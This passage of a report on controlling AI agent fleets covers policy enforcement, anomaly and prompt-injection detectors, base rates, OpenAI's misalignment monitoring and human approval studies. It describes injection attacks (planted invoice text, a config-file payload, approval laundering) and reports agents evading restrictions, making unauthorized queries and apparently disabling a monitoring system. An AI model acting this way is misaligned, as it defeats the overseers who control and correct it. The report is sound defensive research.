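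Enforced rules interfere more with legitimate work when it resembles an attack. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy under which the agent may pay only people whom the user named or has paid before. The resulting rule blocks payment to an account number that appears only in a document, whether the document is an attacker's invoice or a real bill from a new supplier. In the worst of AgentDojo's four settings, rules of this kind lowered success on harmless tasks by 76 percentage points.

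### Following data from one agent to another

FORGE's rules can depend on where the data behind a call came from. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. One rule by Palumbo and colleagues addresses the "lethal trifecta" by denying any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Anything that depends on untrusted input, directly or through any number of steps, also counts as untrusted.

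These labels persist when one agent hands work to another. For example, one purchasing agent might read a new account number in an email and pass it to a second agent, which makes the payment. The second agent never saw the email, and its call looks normal. FORGE still records that the payment depends on the email, so a rule can stop it.

In the test with the merger plans, FORGE prevented the leak in every trial under every policy tested, and the agent could still email a harmless summary to a colleague. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a team of five agents that assess drug side effects using a US Food and Drug Administration database. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval in each session before it queried the database. When this requirement was only in their prompts, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs. When FORGE enforced it, they made none, and all 15 answers were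 still correct. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, mainly because agents had to ask for approval and try again after a refusal.

Tracking influence tends to block too much, because a model's output might depend on anything it has read. On AgentDojo, FORGE cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content, reduced task completion to 33.2%. The stricter policy would nearly shut down the purchasing fleet, since reading suppliers' emails is part of its job.

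### What the rules miss

Whether the user authorized a particular action is hard to turn into data. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. If a customer says "yes" to three changes listed together, the policy doesn't specify whether that counts as one confirmation or three. Yu and colleagues counted each "yes" as confirming one change, and found that 66.3% of the unprotected agent's changes broke the policy. If one "yes" can cover the whole list, the figure is 36.8%. LeanGuard ties each approval to one exact action, but something still has to convert the conversation into an approval. In the tests a language model did this, and some of the approvals it recorded were wrong. Sankar and colleagues' proof does not cover that step.

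Checking which tool the agent uses also isn't enough. Shang and colleagues built a dataset called PolicyGym, whose test set includes 687 episodes in which an agent breaks a policy with a tool it is allowed to use. For example, it may transfer more than a $500 limit allows or open someone else's record. A list of permitted tools would miss all of these violations. Rules about arguments and records can catch them, and Shang and colleagues used such rules to help label the dataset. But each rule has to fit its tool, and the facts it needs have to be available before the call runs. For policies that haven't been turned into code, the researchers trained a language model to judge the calls, and it let violations through in about 8% of the episodes.

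Some harmful calls satisfy every condition in a sensible policy. When Yu and colleagues attacked an agent under their banking rules, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. A supplier on the fleet's approved list could also plant text that makes an agent prefer its products, and the payment rule would not block the purchase. Shi, He and colleagues state that Progent cannot stop this kind of manipulation.

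Rules on tool calls also don't cover harmful content in the agent's replies to the user. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks aimed at the agent's reply succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

### Learning rules from failures

Software can help write rules for cases that nobody anticipated, once the first failure has revealed them. In the Organizational Control Layer, a language model proposes a new rule when a violation gets through. The system then runs the agent with and without the rule against three hostile and three honest test partners. It keeps the rule only if no violations get through in the trial, the rule catches at least one, and it does not increase the number of legitimate steps blocked. Learned rules can add restrictions but cannot relax the fixed rules.

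Shi, Liu and colleagues tried this on an agent that sells goods to simulated buyers. They gave the seller deliberately weak instructions, so its violation rates are probably higher than in a normal deployment. The process produced 26 families of candidate rules, and three rules remained at the end. All three were about privacy, including one that dealt with moving payment off the platform. With new buyers, the three rules cut the share of adversarial episodes with a violation from 57.0% to 31.1%, and they blocked nothing in episodes with honest buyers.

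The researchers also tried adding one rule from each of the 26 families, including those that had failed the trial. Violations fell slightly further, to 28.9% of adversarial episodes, but the rules now falsely blocked a step in 13.3% of honest episodes. That is only 6 of 45 episodes, so the true rate is uncertain, although a repeat with a Claude model as the seller gave a similar 16.7%. The 23 extra rules added almost no protection, and users who keep running into false blocks tend to loosen the rules.

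Even with the three good rules, almost a third of the adversarial episodes contained a violation. Some buyers tried to talk the seller out of its role and others wasted its time, and no rule against either passed the trial. Learning rules seems to work best when a failure shows up as a simple pattern in the records. In a simulated shop, Shi, Liu and colleagues found an agent ordering goods that were already on their way. They added a learned rule that blocks an order while an earlier one for the same product from the same supplier is still undelivered. It stopped the duplicates in all 12 risky cases and allowed all 12 normal orders. The purchasing fleet could use this rule almost unchanged, with an exception for customers who want a second delivery.

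### The fleet's 400 irreversible actions

Suppose the purchasing company now writes rules for the 360 emails and 40 Fedwire payments that its agents send each day. Software can build the routine emails about delivery dates from a fixed template and send them only to the address on file. Rules settle 310 of the emails this way, allowing nearly all and denying the few with an unknown address. They also settle 30 of the payments, most of which are within the limits and go to approved suppliers whose bank details have not changed recently. A separate rule stops agents from changing suppliers' bank details. Accounts staff make those changes after phoning the supplier.

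The rules have then settled 340 of the 400 irreversible actions, leaving 50 emails in the agent's own words and 10 payments over a limit. These 60 arrive once every eight minutes on average, compared with once every 72 seconds for all 400. The numbers are invented, and how many actions are left depends mostly on how many emails fit the template. If only half did, 190 actions would be left. The 60 are also harder to judge than the average action, because the rules have already settled the easy ones. A friendly email about delivery dates may accept new contract terms in its last sentence, and a payment of $7,400 may be a mistake or a large order in a busy month.

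## Detecting behaviour that no rule foresaw

The purchasing company's rules settle 340 of the fleet's 400 irreversible actions a day, but they catch only the problems that somebody anticipated. An agent that reads every supplier's contract before ordering a box of toner breaks no rule, and neither does one that suddenly stops checking stock levels before it buys. A detector could flag both, because it compares what an agent does with a record of earlier behaviour. Some detectors learn from normal runs alone. Others also learn from examples of mistakes or attacks, which helps them recognise similar ones but may not help with other kinds.

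### From normal runs to an alert

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns which orders of tool calls are normal. One of the test agents directs patients at a clinic. It looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then calls a tool for each department the patient should visit. The detector works from the log of a gateway that all the calls pass through. It needs each tool's name, inputs and outputs, and the order of the calls, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

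The software first sorts the tools into levels by their order in normal runs. The keyword tool goes at the top and the description tool below it. The departments share the third level, because some patients visit orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse. The software then cuts each run into short units that pass down through the levels once. A run that visits both departments becomes two units, each with the same two opening calls and one department. Without this step, the detector would need examples of every combination of departments in advance.

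Next, a language model turns each unit into a condition and an action, such as knee pain (the condition) and a visit to orthopaedics (the action), and merges units that use the same tools. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule accepts either complaint.

TraceAegis splits each new run into units in the same way and checks whether each unit has appeared before. If the agent called a department before looking up any symptoms, that unit is new and the detector raises an alert. If every unit has appeared before, the detector compares the run with the learned conditions. It would raise an alert if the agent had sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the calls were in a normal order.

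Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The published scores imply false-positive rates of about 3% and 7%. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the false-positive rate on clinic runs was about 36%, so the choice of language model matters a lot. Cutting runs into units matters too. Without it, accuracy on clinic runs with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 95% to 42%.

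The detector also caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers inside a technology company disturbed the sequence of calls made by an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a payload hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. Checking each call separately could easily miss this, because each call was one the agent normally makes.

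A method like this treats unfamiliar behaviour as suspicious, so it will also raise alerts when the work changes for good reasons. If the purchasing company gave its agents a tool for comparing delivery costs, every run that used it would contain a new unit until someone updated the detector. The detector can also miss harmful behaviour, which is harder to notice than a false alert. If a fraud was already under way when the company collected its normal runs, the detector would learn the fraud as normal.

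### Learning from mistakes

Detectors can also learn from examples of mistakes. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the step at which a run went wrong. They had few labelled mistakes to train on, so they made their own. They took nearly 32,000 correct runs, changed one step in a copy of each, and had another model continue from there. Some changes made the agent use the wrong tool, while others added a pointless loop or made it carry on after the task was finished. Because the researchers had chosen which step to change, they already knew where each run went wrong.

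TrajAD checks a run at regular intervals. If it finds a mistake, it halts the agent and returns it to the state just before the faulty step, so the agent can retry without starting again. In tests, its recall was 82%. It identified the exact step and gave a roughly matching description of the error 54% of the time, compared with less than 10% for models without its training. When the researchers left one field out of the training data, the rate for that field was 38%.

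Finding the exact step matters because rolling back too far discards good work and not rolling back far enough keeps the mistake. Rolling back works only for actions that the system can undo. Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate, which a company would want to know before letting the detector halt its agents.

Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than natural ones. For *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead collected 31,264 runs by agents built on six models and had a language model label the faults. Among the runs that passed the task's final test, 9.3% contained a fault along the way. For example, an agent might write to a file without first resolving an ambiguity in the request, and happen to guess correctly.

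The researchers then trained a detector on the labelled runs. It found 81% of the faulty runs in the test set and flagged 164 of the 2,255 normal ones, a false-positive rate of 7.3%. GPT-5.4 found the same share of faulty runs without special training, but it flagged about 35% of the normal ones.

Part of that gap seems to come from lacking a definition of a fault. On 300 runs that people had labelled, 17% of GPT-5.4's alerts were correct. When its instructions included full definitions of the faults, this rose to 41%, close to the trained detector's 45%. The two people who labelled the runs also initially disagreed on 22 of them, about 7%. For this kind of behaviour, a false-positive rate well below 7% may be hard to measure, because some of the detector's apparent errors will be errors in the labels.

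### Looking inside the calls

A company protecting its customers' privacy might prefer a detector that never reads the content of tool calls. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how much such a detector would miss. One version used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response. Another used the text of the arguments and responses, converted into numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar values.

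Zavrak compared them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The version with metadata scored 0.64 and the one with content scored 0.92. The attacks mostly changed what the tools received or returned and left the pattern of calls unchanged, so the metadata contained little evidence of them.

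The best result, 0.975, came from a fairly simple classifier made of decision trees. It caught 93% of attacked sessions and flagged 7% of harmless ones. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64% of attacked sessions and flagged 27% of harmless ones.

Attacks that changed only a tool's input were the hardest to catch. One of the detectors that read content caught only 21 of 57 such attacks. This is a serious weakness for a fleet of purchasing agents, because a payment with a thief's account number looks almost exactly like a correct one. A rule that compares the account number with the one on file would catch the change every time.

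### Screening what the agent reads

Prompt-injection detectors check the content that tools return before the agent reads it. Most are small classifiers, and toolkits often include them because they require no change to the agent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (October 2026) re-tested fifteen detectors by replaying the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. No attack was present, so any flag was a false alarm.

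False-positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo. If each flag had stopped the task, the detector would have stopped 69.1% of harmless tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update.

The rate for tasks is much higher because one false alarm is enough to stop a task. If a detector flags each harmless output with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs on average, so the formula gives 71% for ProtectAI v2, close to the measured figure. Even a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would stop about 40% of tasks with 50 outputs.

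Tests on ordinary writing gave little sign of these results. In those tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages. Tool outputs are often lists of labelled fields, and this format itself seems to trigger some detectors. When Liu removed the field names from one set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

Some of the newer detectors did much better. One from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 0.7% of those in τ-bench. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench. However, these attacks used fixed, published wording, and an attacker who could try different wordings against the detector would probably get more through.

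### Why good scores carry over badly

At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's test were not among them, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of text.

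Training on the wording of an attack did not help PIGuard detect it in a new context. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of those in its training data and 56% of the others. The Horizon-Labs detector had trained on injections inside documents and tool responses. Liu found no text from the test benchmarks in the training sets checked, so the detector apparently generalised from the form of the input rather than from specific text.

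Detectors that analyse whole runs have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several such detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs, and tested them on AgentDojo. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. One of these designs scored 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. Within each benchmark, superficial features such as fixed attack phrases were enough to separate attacked runs from harmless ones, but those features were missing from the other benchmark.

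Even a test on one benchmark can be too easy if the same tasks appear in training. Zavrak's metadata detector scored 0.90 when the training and test tasks overlapped and 0.64 when they did not, probably because it had learned which tools went with which task. New tools can also change which detector performs best. When Abbasi and colleagues reduced the share of calls to familiar tools below about half, the ranking of their detectors reversed. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this, and seems worth doing for any fleet of agents whose tools keep changing.

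Benchmarks also differ from real work in how common attacks are. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and that no evaluation varied that share. When the researchers assumed that 2% of sessions were attacked, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alarms for every real one. Between 4% and 12% of alerts were real, depending on how many harmless sessions looked suspicious.

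A language model that checks whether each action serves the user's request generalised better. Abbasi and colleagues tested one such model, AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, and it scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. But if 2% of sessions were attacked, only about 10% of its alerts would be correct.

### Five harmful actions in 50,000

A base rate of 2% is probably far too high for an ordinary company. Suppose 5 of the purchasing fleet's 50,000 daily actions are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%, and a detector catches 90% of them. It would then raise an average of 4.5 real alarms a day. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

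| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the company gets about one alarm a minute during an eight-hour day, and more than 99% of them are false. Catching more of the harmful actions would barely help, because a detector that caught all five would still produce 500 false alarms. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help far more, but 11 out of 12 alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless actions.

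Most of the detectors above fall far short of that. Some judge whole runs, which reduces the number of alarms but doesn't solve the problem. If the fleet's 50,000 actions form 5,000 runs of ten calls, and five runs are harmful, a detector with TraceAegis's results on purchasing would raise about 350 false alarms a day and fewer than five real ones.

The company can reduce false alarms by checking only the actions where a mistake would matter most. Suppose all five harmful actions are among the fleet's 400 irreversible ones. On average, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about four false alarms and 4.5 real ones on those 400 actions, so more than half of its alarms would be real. The detector is as accurate as before, but harmful actions are 125 times as common among the actions it now checks.

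This works only if the harmful actions are in the smaller group. Some trouble starts with harmless-looking steps, such as an agent reading files it doesn't need. The detector can still use those steps as evidence if it reads the whole run and raises an alarm only when the agent attempts something irreversible. The company would then miss harm that involves no irreversible action, like a long series of slightly wrong stock orders, and would need occasional audits to find it.

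### Blocking or alerting afterwards

A detector that blocks flagged actions can prevent harm, but its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. If it only sends alerts afterwards, the work continues and false alarms mostly take up the time of the people who read them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes both uses, in which monitoring triggers either automatic safeguards or human review. It also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

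The detectors that Zavrak and Abbasi and colleagues tested judge a session only after it ends, which changes what their detection rates mean. If one of them catches 90% of attacks, it does so after the agent has acted, which is too late to stop a Fedwire payment.

The purchasing company could therefore hold a flagged Fedwire payment until someone reviews it, but let a flagged edit to a draft order go through with an alert. It can also set different thresholds for the two actions. With only 40 Fedwire payments a day, even a 5% false-positive rate holds up about two legitimate ones, which is acceptable if a missed theft would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The same rate on the 5,000 daily edits to draft orders would produce 250 false alarms about changes that anyone could undo.

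### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI monitors its employees' coding agents mainly by raising alerts after the agents have acted. In March 2026, it reported that it was checking 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

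Thirty minutes is fast for a person, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in that time. The missing 0.1% of traffic is also a concern because it came mainly from custom and local setups, and unusual setups are the most likely to lack other safeguards.

The monitoring mostly found agents that were too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI had seen no sabotage or scheming. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, and others they had not reported. That is encouraging, but it is a fairly weak test, because employees can report only what they notice. It also doesn't show how well the monitor would detect an agent that was trying to hide.

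A company's best model is more likely than a weaker one to interpret a strong agent's actions correctly, but if the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, they may share blind spots or even cooperate. OpenAI therefore checked each run with several monitors, including older models. This probably helps, although models from one company may still share many faults.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that by October had grown to four automated layers before the human response. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The next three are a model reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The base-rate arithmetic suggests why a company would want these layers. A check that takes little compute can cover all the traffic and raise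 many false alarms, as long as a more careful check examines them before they reach a person. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is a harder test than comparing it with employees' reports.

The monitor also needs protection. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported in October that some of the company's agents had switched off a system meant to watch for misbehaviour. A detector, like the strongest rules, should therefore run where the agent can't access it, and if it suddenly stops reporting, that should be treated as an alert.

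Outsiders can do little to check how well such a system works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitoring. The first claim is that monitors cover every internal use of the company's agents, and the second is that they would detect an agent operating outside its developers' control. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Coverage is easier to check, since evaluators can compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored ones. To test detection, evaluators need realistic examples of misbehaviour that the monitor was not trained on. Results from PIGuard and AgentDrift suggest that these examples will have to come from the company's own agents and tools.

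## What human reviewers catch and how to hand them a decision

The actions that rules and detectors leave undecided usually go to a person. At the purchasing company these are 50 emails and 10 payments a day, plus anything a detector flags. This works only if the person notices when a request is wrong. In some experiments fewer than one person in ten noticed a problem, while in others people refused three-quarters of the harmful requests.

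### One dangerous command among dozens

The largest experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026, gave one of the lower figures. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

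Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

With so many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The decline over a session is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who had already got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest. Tiredness during the session can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Many were probably already in the habit of approving prompts, or never thought of checking them as part of the job.

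Psychologists studied both problems long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect it to what Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

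Reviewers probably also miss dangerous commands because such commands are rare. In laboratory tasks modelled on airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in the 2000s that people missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. Searchers who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner. Spotting one bad prompt among dozens of harmless ones is a similar task, although reading a command is not the same as scanning an image. No experiment on agents has yet tested this directly by varying the share of harmful requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing so as a next step.

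### Would a specialist do better?

Anthropic's testers had little reason to care about the command, since the code belonged to nobody they knew and a deleted database would have cost them nothing. They were also in the middle of another task. It should help an accountant who reviews ten payments a day for her own company that she knows the suppliers, answers for the losses and is at the screen only to review payments. But the testers' command was clearly dangerous, while the payments that reach her looked plausible enough to get past the rules.

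It isn't clear how skilled the testers were, because Anthropic's text calls them professional testers while the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers.

Skill did seem to help in a smaller study. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each build six small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal, and the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates mean little, but the trend is plausible. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

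Time spent on a task indicated whether participants had fixed the defect better than their confidence did. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

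A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are too small to show how quickly alertness fades.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that technical expertise did not help people notice a compromised agent. The study gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had already compromised. With only a standing security notice on the screen, people noticed something odd 8.6% of the time. The rate was 6.8% for people with advanced technical skills and 9.6% for everyone else. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of the output but trust the process behind it. That may be right,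 but a gap this size could easily be chance.

Neither study tested specialists reviewing requests in a system they knew well. The programmers worked on unfamiliar exercises, and Li and colleagues' experts knew about software but not about the company whose résumés or emails they were handling. Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the question, in which people would review a few requests a day in their own systems, with a harmful one every few weeks.

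### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code; it had earlier reported 93%. The high rate may not be due to carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 999 of every 1,000 were harmless. The approval rate is weak evidence of how well people review unless we know how many of the approved requests were bad, so the experiment with the swapped command is more informative.

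Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they read many plans closely enough to disagree with them. The rejections aren't direct evidence of better safety checks, because people often reject a plan over taste or because the agent misunderstood the request.

The settings users choose are stronger evidence that prompts wear people out. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every command and another 43% who allow programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell can. About 62% had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% figure therefore leaves out many actions that users had already allowed to run without a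 prompt.

Practitioners describe the same drift. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures are probably worse.

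### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with its model reviewer, auto mode, in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

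The figures are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they don't show that manual approval leads to more than twice as much serious harm. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each group contain serious harm, so the two modes are equally safe. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate is 2.4%. The whole difference then comes from extra false flags in auto mode, which could happen just because its sessions run longer and give the pipeline more to flag.

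Users also choose their mode. Someone working on a production database may keep manual approval on because the work is dangerous, which would make manual sessions look worse. Bolder users may prefer auto mode, which would make auto sessions look worse. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but both forms of selection would remain at higher severities. Assigning the mode at random and counting serious harms per 1,000 sessions, flagged or not, would give a much fairer comparison. Anthropic, which would like people to use auto mode, has published only the comparison among flagged sessions.

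### Why some experiments look better

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

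This task was easier than the one Anthropic's testers faced because more than a third of the requests were out of place, each came in plain language, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Some of the overreach was also mild. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

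Another group of 35 people first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. It isn't clear why the rules made people more lenient. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

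Participants reported feeling equally in control under each design, even though the rules gave them less protection. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. If the purchasing company already knows that no agent should change a supplier's bank details, a "never" rule is safer.

Supervising an agent can also narrow what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people using manipulative websites themselves with people watching an agent use them. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, watching an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but added mental effort and drew their attention away from other parts of the screen.

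### Building the request

Suppose an agent asks to pay the paper supplier $7,400, which exceeds the $5,000 limit in the company's payment rule. A good request to the accountant might look like this invented example.

```
Pay        $7,400 to the paper supplier by Fedwire
Effect     Final once sent, no undo
           Month's spending goes from $150,000 to $157,400
Why asked  Over the $5,000 limit for one payment
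Records    Last six payments to this supplier: $1,600-$2,100
           Invoice arrived today by email [open]
           No matching order found
Agent's    "Larger order for the autumn catalogue"
reason     (not checked)

Pay | Change | Refuse this payment | Refuse and stop the task
No answer by 16:00: refused
```

A request for human review starts with the exact action and its effects, taken from the company's records. The best evidence for this comes from Hossain and colleagues, who recruited 80 volunteers. Each used one of four displays to decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one case, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

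| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last display had a sentence just above the buttons stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer had to decide whether that broke the user's instructions.

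Most of the large overall fall, from 55% to 24%, came from giving people the facts at all. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, at 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating it did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two displays. Reviewers with more information also refused slightly more harmless requests. Half of all requests were harmful, so these volunteers had a good reason to stay alert that the accountant will not have.

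The agent's own account belongs at the bottom, marked as unchecked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how people used a web-browsing agent. One participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In a later test, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster, but it did not make their final judgements noticeably more accurate, and it left them more confident when they missed an error. Each of these studies had only 12 participants.

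None of these studies isolated the effect of the order in which reviewers see the action and the explanation. The case for putting the explanation last rests partly on older work on anchoring, which Mitchell and colleagues also review. That work suggests people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

The request should also make checking easy, which is why it includes a link that opens the invoice. Li and colleagues tried alerts that interrupted people at risky moments, and the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 8.6% to 25.0%. The gain was larger when checking was quick. The share rose from 6.3% to 40% for a task with cover letters, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel plans, which take longer to verify. However, some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, because the warnings made the system look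 well protected.

### Binding the approval and offering real choices

An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. Otherwise an agent could get approval to send a harmless "report.csv" and then rewrite the file before sending it. Hossain and colleagues cite work on this problem under the name "approval laundering". To prevent it, the software can compute a fingerprint of the tool's name, the arguments and any attached file when it displays the request, and again just before the action runs. If the amount, the account number or a single character of the file has changed, the approval no longer counts. An approval should also expire and work only once. Engineers can test whether a changed request gets through without running an experiment on people. But the fingerprint check doesn't help if the reviewer approves the wrong thing.

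Reviewers need to be able to change a request as well as approve or reject it. The accountant might, for example, send the payment by ACH instead of Fedwire, which leaves a chance of reversing some kinds of mistake. The changed request then has to go through the rules again, because she could also enter $74,000 by accident.

Salerno and colleagues recommend giving reviewers separate ways to refuse one action and to refuse a whole approach. The distinction matters when an agent looks for another route after each denial. If the accountant refuses the $7,400 payment because the invoice looks fake, she doesn't want the agent to try again with two payments of $3,700.

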